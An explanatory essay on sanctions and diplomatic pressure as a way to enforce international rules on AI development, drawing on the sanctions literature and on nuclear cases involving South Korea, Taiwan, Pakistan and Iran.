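# Sanctions and diplomatic pressure as means of enforcing rules on AI

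## What sanctions are, how they are meant to work and how often they do

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or technology that governments impose to change, limit or condemn someone's conduct. States usually turn to sanctions and diplomatic pressure when someone breaks a rule and nobody wants to go to war over it. Governments have used sanctions against invasions, military coups, terrorist groups and nuclear weapons programmes. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem of how to respond without force when a state or company breaks an agreed rule, for instance by training a more powerful system than the rule permits. No binding worldwide agreement on advanced AI exists yet, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields.

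Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, traces sanctions back to 432 BCE, when Athens restricted trade with the city of Megara. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, counted 596 commercial, military and financial sanctions in force at the end of 2023, excluding those on individuals for corruption or human-rights abuses. The United States led 47% of them, and the United Nations accounted for 6%. Typically, then, one government or bloc imposes sanctions without UN backing, and the same is true of the measures governments have so far taken over AI.

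### The instruments

The government or group that imposes sanctions is the sender. The state, company or person they fall on is the target.

Diplomatic pressure ranges from a private protest to a complete break in relations. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists its formal steps as recalling or expelling an ambassador, closing embassies and ending contact. Article 41 of the UN Charter includes severing diplomatic relations among the Security Council's options, but *UN Sanctions* (Security Council Report, 2013) listed no such UN measure in effect at the time.

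An asset freeze stops a person or organisation from using money and property within the sender's reach. Sabatini and Isard point out that a freeze also rules out most ordinary business with the target and can extend to firms the target owns or controls.

Export controls require exporters to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or services to certain buyers or countries. Iacoviello classes controls on semiconductors as "technological sanctions", alongside the older trade and financial kinds. The US tool mentioned most often in connection with AI is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that exporters may not send controlled items to without a licence.

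Secondary sanctions are penalties on third parties for dealing with a sanctioned target. A large economy can use them to press foreign banks and firms to stop dealing with the target, even if they have no dispute with it themselves. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this pressure on outsiders with the $8.9 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas paid in penalties for processing transactions for countries under US sanctions.

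Senders use these instruments for different purposes, and much of the argument over whether sanctions "work" comes from confusing them. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) distinguishes three purposes. Coercion aims to make the target change course. Constraint aims to deny it the means to carry on, or at least to make carrying on slower and more expensive. Signalling marks a rule as broken, both for the target and for anyone else who might be tempted to break it. The UN's sanctions on al-Qaida are a clear case of constraint. Since September 2001 the Security Council has made no specific demand that the group's leaders change their behaviour, and the aim has been to keep money and weapons from them. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that signalling is more than a gesture, because a sender who accepts losses at home in order to condemn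 something shows that it means the condemnation.

What sanctions can restrict in AI depends on how developers build and release their systems. Developers need compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity, to train and run AI models, and export controls can restrict chips because they are physical goods. A developer who is short of chips can still benefit from a rival's work through distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its trained parameters (the numbers that determine what it does), so there is no further sale to block once it is published.

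### When threats deter and when relief persuades

In Iacoviello's account, senders coerce a target by penalizing it until it loses more by keeping a policy than it thinks the policy is worth.

Take a government that is deciding whether to start a forbidden programme. Let V be the value of the programme to that government if it succeeds, and s the chance that it does. Let C be the cost of sanctions to the target, and p the chance that senders actually impose them. Going ahead brings an expected gain of s × V and an expected loss of p × C. Holding back brings neither. So the threat of sanctions deters if

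p × C > s × V

Once sanctions are in place, the choice looks different. A target that carries on pays C for certain and keeps its hope of s × V. A target that stops gives up s × V, and it escapes the sanctions only if the senders lift them. Call the chance of that q. With probability 1 − q the target has stopped and goes on paying anyway. Comparing s × V − C with −(1 − q) × C, the target stops only if

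q × C > s × V

C now means the cost still to come, since the target can't recover past losses whatever it does. The numbers below are made up to illustrate how the two conditions behave, starting from V = 100, s = 0.5 and C = 80.

| Situation | Sanctions side | Programme side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target thinks sanctions 90% likely | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Never starts |
| Target thinks sanctions 50% likely | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | 50 | Goes ahead |
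| Sanctions in place, relief 30% likely | 0.3 × 80 = 24 | 50 | Carries on |
| Sanctions in place, relief 70% likely | 0.7 × 80 = 56 | 50 | Stops |
| Relief certain, but new suppliers have halved C | 1 × 40 = 40 | 50 | Carries on |
| Relief 30% likely, but export controls have cut s to 0.2 | 0.3 × 80 = 24 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Stops |

The same sanctions, costing the same 80, succeed or fail depending on what the target believes about the sender. Before the sender imposes sanctions, the target has to believe that it will. This is harder to believe when sanctions would hurt the sender too. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted Italy's credit and arms purchases but left out oil, the commodity that mattered most, partly because its members feared for their own economies.

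Once sanctions are imposed, the target has to believe that the sender will lift them if it complies, and governments are often careless about this. A target that expects sanctions to last whatever it does has no reason to comply, and Iacoviello notes that it will put its effort into adaptation and evasion. He gives the example of US restrictions on China's access to advanced chip-making technology, which few people expect the United States to lift in the foreseeable future, whatever China does. If so, q is close to zero and those controls cannot coerce China, though they can still constrain it, which means lowering s.

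C also tends to shrink as targets find other suppliers, helped by protector states (states that supply or shield a sanctioned target). Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimated that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24% relative to its trade with countries that imposed none. They also found that trading with China, India and Turkey had become much cheaper for Russia, possibly by enough to leave it better off on balance. They warn that these estimates are relative and need cautious reading, but the direction fits what Biersteker and van Bergeijk report for sanctions in general. About 40% of the successes in changing a target's behaviour come in the first year, while some 60% of the failures ran for more than three years. Part of that pattern arises simply because a success ends the case and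 a failure lets it continue, but the rest is plausibly due to targets adjusting to the sanctions.

The model oversimplifies by treating the target as one actor that adds up gains and losses. An authoritarian government can shift the losses onto its opponents and spare its supporters, so that the people who decide feel little of C, though civilians may feel a great deal of it. Leaders who expect to lose power or their lives if they give in will gamble on bad odds. And a government that regards a programme as a matter of national survival may put V so high that no feasible sanction can match it. Applying the model to AI requires estimating how highly governments would value a decisive lead, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of a chip embargo.

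### How often sanctions work

The most quoted figure, about one in three, comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, whose third edition rests on 174 case studies. The quarrel over it concerns the second edition, of 1990, which covered 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, a rate usually given as 34%. (Felbermayr and colleagues put the 1990 rate at around a quarter, which does not fit that count.)

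Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, describes how Hufbauer and colleagues scored sanctions. They gave each case a mark from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got what it wanted, and another from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions had contributed. They then multiplied the two marks and counted 9 or more as a success. A success thus needs at least a 3 on both scales, because 4 × 2 is only 8. The result depends heavily on the second mark, which is a judgement about causes in situations where armies, spies and mediators were often at work as well. Jentleson complains that the evidence behind the marks was limited, selective and mostly second-hand.

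Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and rejected 35 of them. He argued that direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 cases and that 6 others were not economic sanctions. In 8 cases he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, and 3 he could not decide. That leaves 5 successes in 115 cases, or 4.3%. The rate is 4.6% if the 6 cases that were not economic sanctions are also removed from the total.

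Pape gives three good reasons to expect sanctions to fail. Nationalism makes populations willing to suffer, modern administrations are good at finding substitutes, and rulers without either advantage can still shift the burden onto people whose support they do not need. But his standard is severe, because he asked whether sanctions could achieve political goals independently of force, and sanctions are hardly ever used alone. United Nations University reports that diplomacy or mediation accompanied 97% of UN sanctions, and the threat or use of force accompanied 62%. Jentleson thinks some of Pape's reclassifications are stronger than others, and he worries more about the opposite mistake of blaming sanctions for a failure when they worked but the rest of the strategy did not.

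Pape's definition of sanctions also matters for AI because it covers only measures that hurt an economy in order to change a government's political behaviour. He uses the term "strategic embargo" for denying an adversary particular critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in its military capabilities, and treats this as a form of economic warfare. Controls on AI chips fit that description rather well. His 5% figure is about coercion, so it provides almost no evidence on whether such controls slow anybody down.

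The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and practitioners, provides better evidence on constraint. It split 23 UN sanctions regimes into 63 episodes and judged each episode separately for each purpose. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) reports that sanctions were effective in coercing a change of behaviour 10% of the time, in constraining the target 27% of the time and in signalling 27% of the time. The coercion rate rests on only five successful episodes, so judging a couple of episodes differently would change it considerably. Results also varied with the objective. Sanctions against terrorism constrained their targets in two-thirds of the episodes, but the consortium found no success for any purpose in the seven episodes that concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, all of them in Iran or North Korea.

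That zero is weaker evidence against using sanctions to police a dangerous technology than it looks, for two reasons. Biersteker wrote in January 2015, six months before the nuclear agreement with Iran, and he noted that many people credited the promise of suspended sanctions with an important role in the talks. The sample is also very small, at seven episodes in two countries, and it covers the governments most determined to go ahead.

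The largest collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base, with 1,547 from 1950 to 2023. The database lists the stated objectives of each case and classes each objective as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement, a failure or still ongoing. Felbermayr and colleagues report that, of the 455 cases that cited human rights, about 40% are still in force, about 40% ended in total or partial success, about 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure. They also report that sanctions meant to prevent a war succeeded more often than those meant to end one, and that attempts to destabilise a government mostly failed.

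These rates are much more favourable to sanctions than Pape's, and they may overstate how often sanctions work. The coding relies on public documents and on what senders announced when they lifted the sanctions, and a government that wants to end an old policy has good reason to claim that it succeeded. Felbermayr and colleagues give a similar warning. The database also has no separate category for dangerous technology. A demand that a state stop a particular kind of AI development would probably count as an attempt to "change a specific policy", and sanctions with that aim had the highest failure rate among the non-security objectives.

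Sanctions that began in the 2010s and have since ended lasted 2.7 years on average. This average excludes sanctions still in force, so it understates how long a sender should plan for. Some sanctions last for decades, and 5.4% of those from the 1950s are still in force today.

A larger gap in all the figures so far is that they cover only sanctions that were imposed. Yalcin and colleagues state that the Global Sanctions Data Base does not record threats. When a threat works, no sanctions follow, so the figures miss that success. Suppose, again as an illustration, that senders threaten 100 targets and 40 of them back down. The senders then impose sanctions on the other 60, of whom 15 give in. A scholar who studies only imposed sanctions finds 15 successes in 60, or 25%, although the policy as a whole succeeded in 55 cases out of 100. The 60 were the harder cases because the targets for whom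 p × C was larger than s × V had already backed down when threatened.

Morgan and colleagues built a data set that includes threats of sanctions as well as sanctions imposed. It covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. The target gave way in part or in full in 27% of all cases. Counting negotiated settlements as successes too, and excluding cases without a known outcome, raises the success rate to 56%. By that looser definition there were 576 successes, and 262 of them came before any sanctions began. The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that US sanctions against nuclear proliferation also had much of their effect as threats.

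The higher figure also makes sanctions look more effective than they are. Almost half of the cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape would exclude and in which the stakes are usually lower than in disputes over weapons. A settlement may also mean that the sender gave up much of its demand. These objections weaken any single percentage more than they weaken the finding that many targets yield early. The same is true of another finding from the same data, that sanctions succeed more often when several states impose them together. By the strict definition and among cases with a known outcome, joint sanctions succeeded 51% of the time, and those by a single state 31%.

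For AI, a sensible starting estimate of the success rate is between Pape's 5% and the consortium's 10% if sanctions are already in force against a government that has decided to press on. The record supports much more optimism about credible threats made early and jointly to a target that has not yet committed itself.

### Who gets called a "rogue" state

Discussions of enforcement tend to assume that the target is a "rogue" state. In the 1990s US officials used the term mainly for Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Cuba. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but the next administration revived it. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2016) applied it to Russia and Iran.

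International law has no such category. Governments apply the label to one another, and no court or treaty body checks whether it fits, so they are easily accused of letting friends get away with what enemies cannot. Sabatini and Isard urge Western governments to take accusations of hypocrisy and double standards seriously, and note that Brazil, India and South Africa broadly support the international order but are wary of sanctions that individual states use as weapons. A sender needs these countries' cooperation to keep C high.

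The word also makes it harder to think clearly about sanctions. It suggests a government that does not weigh consequences, and threatening such a government would be pointless. A sender that has told its own voters it is dealing with an outlaw will find it harder to grant relief, which lowers q. The word also blurs the difference between a state that breaks an agreement it signed and a non-party, a state that never joined and so has broken no promise, however dangerous its conduct may be.

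The label also doesn't describe who faces sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues find that since the 1990s democracies have been much less likely than autocracies to become targets. But in the data of Morgan and colleagues, which include threats and trade disputes, the most frequent target is the United States, with 103 cases, followed by Japan and South Korea. Allies regularly threaten one another, and an ally usually has more trade to lose than a non-ally.

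## Taiwan, South Korea and Pakistan: nuclear sanctions threatened against allies

Some of the best-documented threats of sanctions against allies date from the years after May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bans members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires them to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India had never joined, and the treaty sets no penalties even for members that violate it. In *Strengthening the non-proliferation regime*, Paul (1996) calls sanctions an implicit option under the treaty. American officials feared that other countries would follow India, and Congress wrote penalties into US law.

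### Sanctions written into law

A country can get the material for a bomb by enriching uranium or by reprocessing, which means separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have civilian uses, so a government can buy either technology and insist that it only wants electricity. Senator Stuart Symington's amendment of June 1976 therefore penalised trade in the technology, whatever the buyer's intentions. It ended US economic and military aid to any country that supplied or received enrichment or reprocessing technology without placing all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to reveal any diversion of material. Senator John Glenn's amendment of 1977 was stricter about reprocessing. It ended aid to any country that traded in that technology, even if the country accepted inspections, and to any state that set off a nuclear explosion and that the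 NPT does not recognise as a nuclear power. The cut-off covered development aid, military grants and training, and credit for buying American weapons, but not ordinary trade.

Before these laws, a president who wanted to punish an ally had to choose to confront it. Under the laws, aid stopped unless the president justified an exception to Congress, which raised p, the target's estimate of how likely sanctions were. Nicholas Miller wrote in a CNAS commentary, *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), that the biggest early weakness of US policy was that the United States had no sustained record of imposing such penalties.

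### South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, and President Park Chung-hee began to doubt that the United States would defend his country. *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr, 2017) uses declassified American files to reconstruct what followed. Park started a secret weapons programme, the 890 Project, and reportedly directed his scientists to build bombs by 1977. To get plutonium, he turned to France, which agreed to sell him a small reprocessing plant. By early 1975 US intelligence agencies had concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons, and missiles to carry them, within ten years.

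Washington wanted South Korea to cancel the reprocessing plant. Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff warned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that North Korea would press its allies for the same capability, and that China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their territory. In July 1975 they sent Kissinger a draft of what the embassy in Seoul should say. The embassy would tell South Korea that the plant could jeopardise American help for its civilian reactors, particularly a pending loan for the Kori II power station from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender. It would also offer support for a reprocessing plant shared by several countries in the region.

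The threat to South Korea's security relationship with the United States was larger than the threat to the loan. Another 1975 memorandum, held by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, warned that the plant could undermine support for the relationship within the United States. In May 1976, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review the entire relationship if South Korea persisted in developing nuclear weapons.

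Seoul at first refused to cancel the plant. In September 1975 the acting foreign minister said that it was for research and that Japan was doing the same without belonging to the NPT. A month later, Burr recounts, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told the South Korean ambassador that one year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador, who had been arguing that the plant was too small to matter, called this "devastating" and conceded that cancellation might be necessary. Even so, Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, reported to Kissinger in November that Seoul had told the French it was going ahead. They gave him the choice of strengthening US opposition, proposing a moratorium, or accepting the plant and trying to limit the risk.

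The other suppliers left Park with no state to protect him, which made it easier for the United States to keep pressing him. Canada made ratification of the NPT a condition of selling South Korea a power reactor. Park ratified in April 1975, after which he could hardly have produced plutonium without IAEA inspectors noticing. A French official told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object to a cancellation if the manufacturer recovered its costs.

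Park Chung Hee ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a declassified CIA report summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) recounts that South Korean leaders denied any military aim even as they backed down. According to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow". They were too confident, because serious concerns about South Korean nuclear activities came up again later, as Burr notes.

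Park gave up the French plant five months before the Symington amendment became law, so automatic sanctions can't explain that decision. He yielded to an administration that was threatening his reactors and his defence and had the support of two other suppliers.

### Taiwan

Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme in response to China's first nuclear test in 1964. Its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research ran a Canadian-supplied reactor of the kind that had made India's plutonium, and was also working on reprocessing. In September 1976, after reports that Taiwan had secretly begun to reprocess fuel, the United States demanded that it stop. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not acquire a reprocessing plant or do related work.

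After IAEA inspections and a visit by American experts raised new doubts in early 1977, US officials expanded their demands. They told Taiwan to end all work on reprocessing and enrichment, shut down the facilities concerned and give up the plutonium it had separated, and they made further nuclear cooperation conditional on its agreement. Taiwan, which was building American power reactors that needed American fuel and relied on the United States for arms, accepted.

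About ten years later the institute was building a new facility for separating plutonium. This time the proof came from its deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, who had been informing the CIA and left for the United States in January 1988. The Reagan administration demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor, and Taiwan shut it down that year.

Julia Macdonald, reviewing Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, suggests two reasons why Taiwan may have tried again after giving way so completely. It may have believed the earlier threats but expected the United States to abandon it whatever it did, or it may have thought it could keep the work hidden. The expectation of abandonment was reasonable, because Washington broke off diplomatic relations in 1979. Pressure stopped the work twice but didn't remove Taiwan's motive, and its concessions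 lasted only as long as someone could see what the institute was doing.

### Pakistan

Pakistan also began a weapons programme in the early 1970s and ordered a French reprocessing plant. The United States withheld aid over the plant in 1977 and restored it in 1978, after France pulled out of the deal. By then Pakistan was building centrifuges to enrich uranium, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought from the Netherlands. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid under the Symington amendment.

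In December 1979 Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. Carter offered Pakistan new aid within weeks. In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the Symington sanctions for six years, which opened the way for a $3.2 billion package of economic and military aid. Congress tried to restore the threat of sanctions in 1985 with the Pressler amendment, which made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so every year through 1989. In October 1990, after Soviet forces had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush did not sign the certification, and aid stopped again.

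By that time Pakistan could build a bomb. It tested several in May 1998, about two weeks after India resumed testing. The United States imposed new sanctions in response, but it eased many within months and lifted the remaining test-related ones in September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan.

The waiver made sanctions very unlikely in the years when they could have done the most good. By the time the threat became real again in 1990, Pakistan's nuclear programme had largely succeeded, so there was little left for sanctions to prevent. The waiver also made rewards less effective. Andrew Coe argues in the roundtable that aid failed to persuade Pakistan to stop because it expected to get the aid either way. Miller thinks a bigger offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked.

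Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, adds that Pakistan was not the only exception. The Carter administration granted waivers to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel after a 1978 law tightened the rules, and Washington kept quiet in public about a suspected South African nuclear test in 1979. She asks how a policy that always gives way to geopolitics can count as a general one. Her description of American conduct is hard to dispute, but if the exceptions had destroyed the threat altogether, we would expect other American clients to have started nuclear programmes in the 1980s. Miller replies that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s. Other governments may have seen Pakistan's waiver as an exception made for one particular war.

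### Miller's argument about the programmes that never began

South Korea and Taiwan are unusual among sanctioned countries because US sanctions rarely succeed against a nuclear programme already under way. Miller's book lists 22 such cases, and sanctions succeeded in 3 of them, or about 14%. Reclassifying one case would change the rate by four or five percentage points, but no plausible reclassification would make it high.

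Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that imposed sanctions have a low success rate because the threat of sanctions works. As with sanctions in general, counting only those imposed leaves out the governments that the threat deterred. In Miller's account, governments that depend heavily on the United States do not start nuclear weapons programs if they believe it will impose sanctions. Less dependent governments may start anyway, and the sanctions that the United States then imposes hardly hurt them. Since the late 1970s, Miller writes, only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued nuclear weapons and faced sanctions.

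On this argument, sanctions can stop a programme that has begun only if the target underestimated either p or C, the cost of the sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan may have underestimated p, since they started before the laws of the 1970s, when they had little reason to expect their protector to punish them. Iraq and Iran may have underestimated C. Matthew Fuhrmann, who also reviewed the book for the roundtable, thinks they backed down (Iran only for a time) because multilateral sanctions hurt them more than they had expected.

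To test the theory, Miller used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and his own data set of US sanctions. He measured dependence by a country's trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it received, and the American troops on its soil. He compared the years before and after 1976, because dependence should restrain governments mainly once the threat of sanctions is credible. Dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the laws came in. In his dissertation, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Miller concludes that this deterrent effect largely accounts for the fall in the number of new programmes. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple since.

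A civilian nuclear industry can make a country dependent on others, as Kori II did for South Korea. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with civilian nuclear power have not been significantly more likely to seek the bomb, although it gives them many of the skills needed to build one. Miller argues that foreign governments can threaten to cut off supplies to these programmes, and that secret weapons work is easier to detect because the programmes involve regular purchases abroad, visible sites that intelligence agencies can watch and, usually, safeguards. A country that trains AI models on imported chips would be similarly exposed to pressure from its suppliers, though no inspectors have access to data centres comparable to the IAEA's access to nuclear sites.

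In his 2019 commentary Miller adds a condition that the simple model of deterrence left out. A threat deters only if the target expects to be safe when it behaves. Let r be the chance that it suffers the sanctions even though it holds back. Going ahead then brings s × V − p × C, holding back brings −r × C, and the threat deters if

(p − r) × C > s × V

In the earlier made-up example, the programme is worth 50 to the target after allowing for the risk of failure, and sanctions would mean a loss of 80. If the target thinks sanctions are 90% likely, it weighs an expected loss of 72 against a gain of 50 and never starts. If it also sees a 30% chance of sanctions when it complies, starting adds only 48 to its expected loss, so it goes ahead. Miller complains that Washington has raised r, the chance of sanctions despite compliance, over three decades by punishing adversaries that had limited their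 programmes.

### Security guarantees, the treaty and the problem of proof

The states that Miller calls dependent are largely the ones the United States protects, and a protected state has less need of a bomb. American guarantees may therefore explain the restraint that he credits to sanctions. South Korea's programme supports this reading, since Park turned to nuclear weapons as US troops were leaving. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) describes a 1977 meeting at which a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that a firmer US nuclear commitment would solve the problem. *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* (Choi, 2014) presents the programme partly as a way for Seoul to bargain with Washington.

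Guarantees and sanctions are difficult to separate, though, because the most painful sanction available against South Korea was to withdraw the guarantee. Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops, so a high score means both more protection and more to lose. Wilshusen (1997) compared South Korea with Taiwan and found that nuclear guarantees alone were not enough to prevent proliferation. The timing also favours Miller somewhat. American protection looked less reliable after the fall of South Vietnam in 1975 than it had ten years earlier. If guarantees were the whole explanation, more allied programmes would probably have appeared after 1975, but they stopped appearing.

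The NPT came into force six years before the Symington amendment, and Fuhrmann suspects that some of the effect Miller attributes to the law was due to the treaty. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, after the treaty took effect but before the sanctions laws did. He also included NPT membership in his analysis and found that membership and dependence each significantly reduced the odds of pursuing a bomb, so both the treaty and sanctions had an effect.

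Measuring either effect precisely may be impossible. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains why for the treaty. Some countries joined because they never wanted nuclear weapons, others joined reluctantly under pressure, and the data look the same for both. In the best attempt to correct for this, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. Hidden intentions could still account for part of that gap. Because programmes are secret, even their starting dates are uncertain. Burr dates Park's to the early 1970s, while the CIA report dates it to late 1974.

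Dependence raises the same difficulty, because governments partly choose how closely to tie themselves to the United States. Comparing the years before and after 1976 helps, since many of these ties were older than the laws. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the other steps the United States took against proliferation after India's test, and the South Korean dates suggest that those steps mattered a good deal. Macdonald notes that the main supplier countries also began to coordinate their export controls in the mid-1970s, through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Miller asks why such controls would have restrained only America's friends, when the Soviet Union belonged to the group too. His own evidence, however, suggests that the suppliers' controls had some effect. European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries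 before 1980, and he finds no clear case of a European government doing so afterwards.

Miller concedes to Macdonald that he has little direct evidence of what the targets were thinking. Few of the relevant documents are open, so he relied heavily on the targets' behaviour and on other scholars' accounts. The evidence therefore supports the claim that American pressure kept dependent states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from making sanctions automatic.

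The United States has since lost some of the leverage behind that pressure. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) reports that the United States supplied 4 of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Russia and China together supplied 19. The United States wanted a binding promise not to enrich uranium when it negotiated a nuclear agreement with Vietnam in 2014. Japan and Russia were both willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions, and the United States settled for a statement of intent.

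## Iran and Libya: sanctions traded for limits on a weapons programme

Iran was much harder for the United States to threaten than South Korea or Taiwan had been. Washington had banned almost all American trade with Iran since 1995 and gave the country no aid or protection, so it had little left to withdraw. Serious pressure had to come from countries that still bought Iranian oil, and arranging it took almost ten years.

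### From Natanz to the Security Council

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The NPT, to which Iran belongs, does not forbid enrichment, but IAEA inspectors found that Iran had for years hidden nuclear work that it was required to report. Britain, France and Germany, often called the E3, persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in 2003. In early 2006 Iran resumed enrichment, and the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council.

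In December 2006 the Council passed resolution 1737, which banned sales of nuclear and missile-related goods to Iran and froze the assets of people and firms involved in the programme. Three more rounds, the last in June 2010, added restrictions on arms, banks and shipping. Russia and China voted for all of them, and none stopped Iran from selling oil.

At the start of 2006 Iran had a single test chain of 164 centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. By the end of 2010 it had installed more than 8,000 and begun enriching some uranium to 20%. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5% and weapons need about 90%, but the early stages take the most effort, so a country that has reached 20% has already done most of the work. The UN measures may have made parts slower and more expensive to buy, but they did not make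 Iran stop enriching.

### How blocking payments cut Iran's oil exports

The United States and the European Union changed their approach in 2011 and 2012. According to Iacoviello, they targeted payments to Iran's central bank rather than the ships that carried the oil. A tanker can change its name and flag, switch off its tracking signal or move its cargo to another vessel at sea, and stopping it takes a navy or a cooperative port. But every buyer has to pay, and most of the money for Iran's oil went through the central bank.

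A US law signed on December 31, 2011 threatened foreign banks that handled significant transactions with the Iranian central bank with the loss of their US accounts, which they needed to deal in dollars. For a bank in Seoul or Mumbai, Iranian business was worth far less than access to dollars. The law exempted banks from countries that were significantly reducing their purchases of Iranian oil, but only for 180 days at a time, so each buyer had a reason to keep cutting. In July 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and barred its insurers, who covered most of the world's tankers, from insuring the cargoes. From February 2013 the remaining buyers had to keep what they owed in accounts in their own countries, where Iran could spend it on local goods or humanitarian supplies but not take it home.

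Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and its oil output fell from about 3.7 million to 2.7 million. The currency lost more than half its market value between late 2011 and late 2012. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey kept buying some Iranian oil throughout, but the sales did not help Iran much while the money stayed abroad.

### The 2015 agreement and its snapback clause

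An interim deal in November 2013 froze most of the programme in return for limited relief. The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed in July 2015 between Iran and six powers: the E3, the United States, Russia and China. Its main limits were these:

| | Before the talks | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 6,104 installed, 5,060 of them enriching, for 10 years |
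| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg for 15 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% | 3.67% for 15 years |
| Inspections | Declared nuclear sites | Access to suspicious sites as well, and monitoring of centrifuge production and uranium supply for 20 to 25 years |

The United States estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

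In January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the cuts, the EU ended its oil embargo, the United States suspended its secondary sanctions, and the UN sanctions resolutions lapsed. Iran's oil exports soon passed 2 million barrels a day again. But most of the American trade embargo stayed in force, and large European banks, which had seen the United States fine BNP Paribas, avoided business with Iran. In a review of the book *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, Davenport (2025) notes that lifting sanctions did not by itself bring the economic benefits Iran had expected.

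The Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any new UN sanctions. To get around this, the snapback clause let any of the six powers notify the Security Council that Iran was in significant breach. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions relief in place. If it failed to, the old sanctions returned, so a single veto of that resolution was enough to restore them. The clause was due to expire in October 2025.

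Iran got nothing equivalent. If the United States broke its commitments, Iran's remedy under the text was to stop keeping its own.

### What brought Iran to agree

The case for crediting sanctions rests mainly on timing. Iran signed the interim deal less than two years after the law on central bank payments. This fits the view of George Lopez, a contributor to the book Davenport reviewed, that sanctions most likely change a state's behaviour within the first two and a half years, if at all. But the deal came almost seven years after the first UN sanctions, and in that time the number of centrifuges rose from a few hundred to about 19,000.

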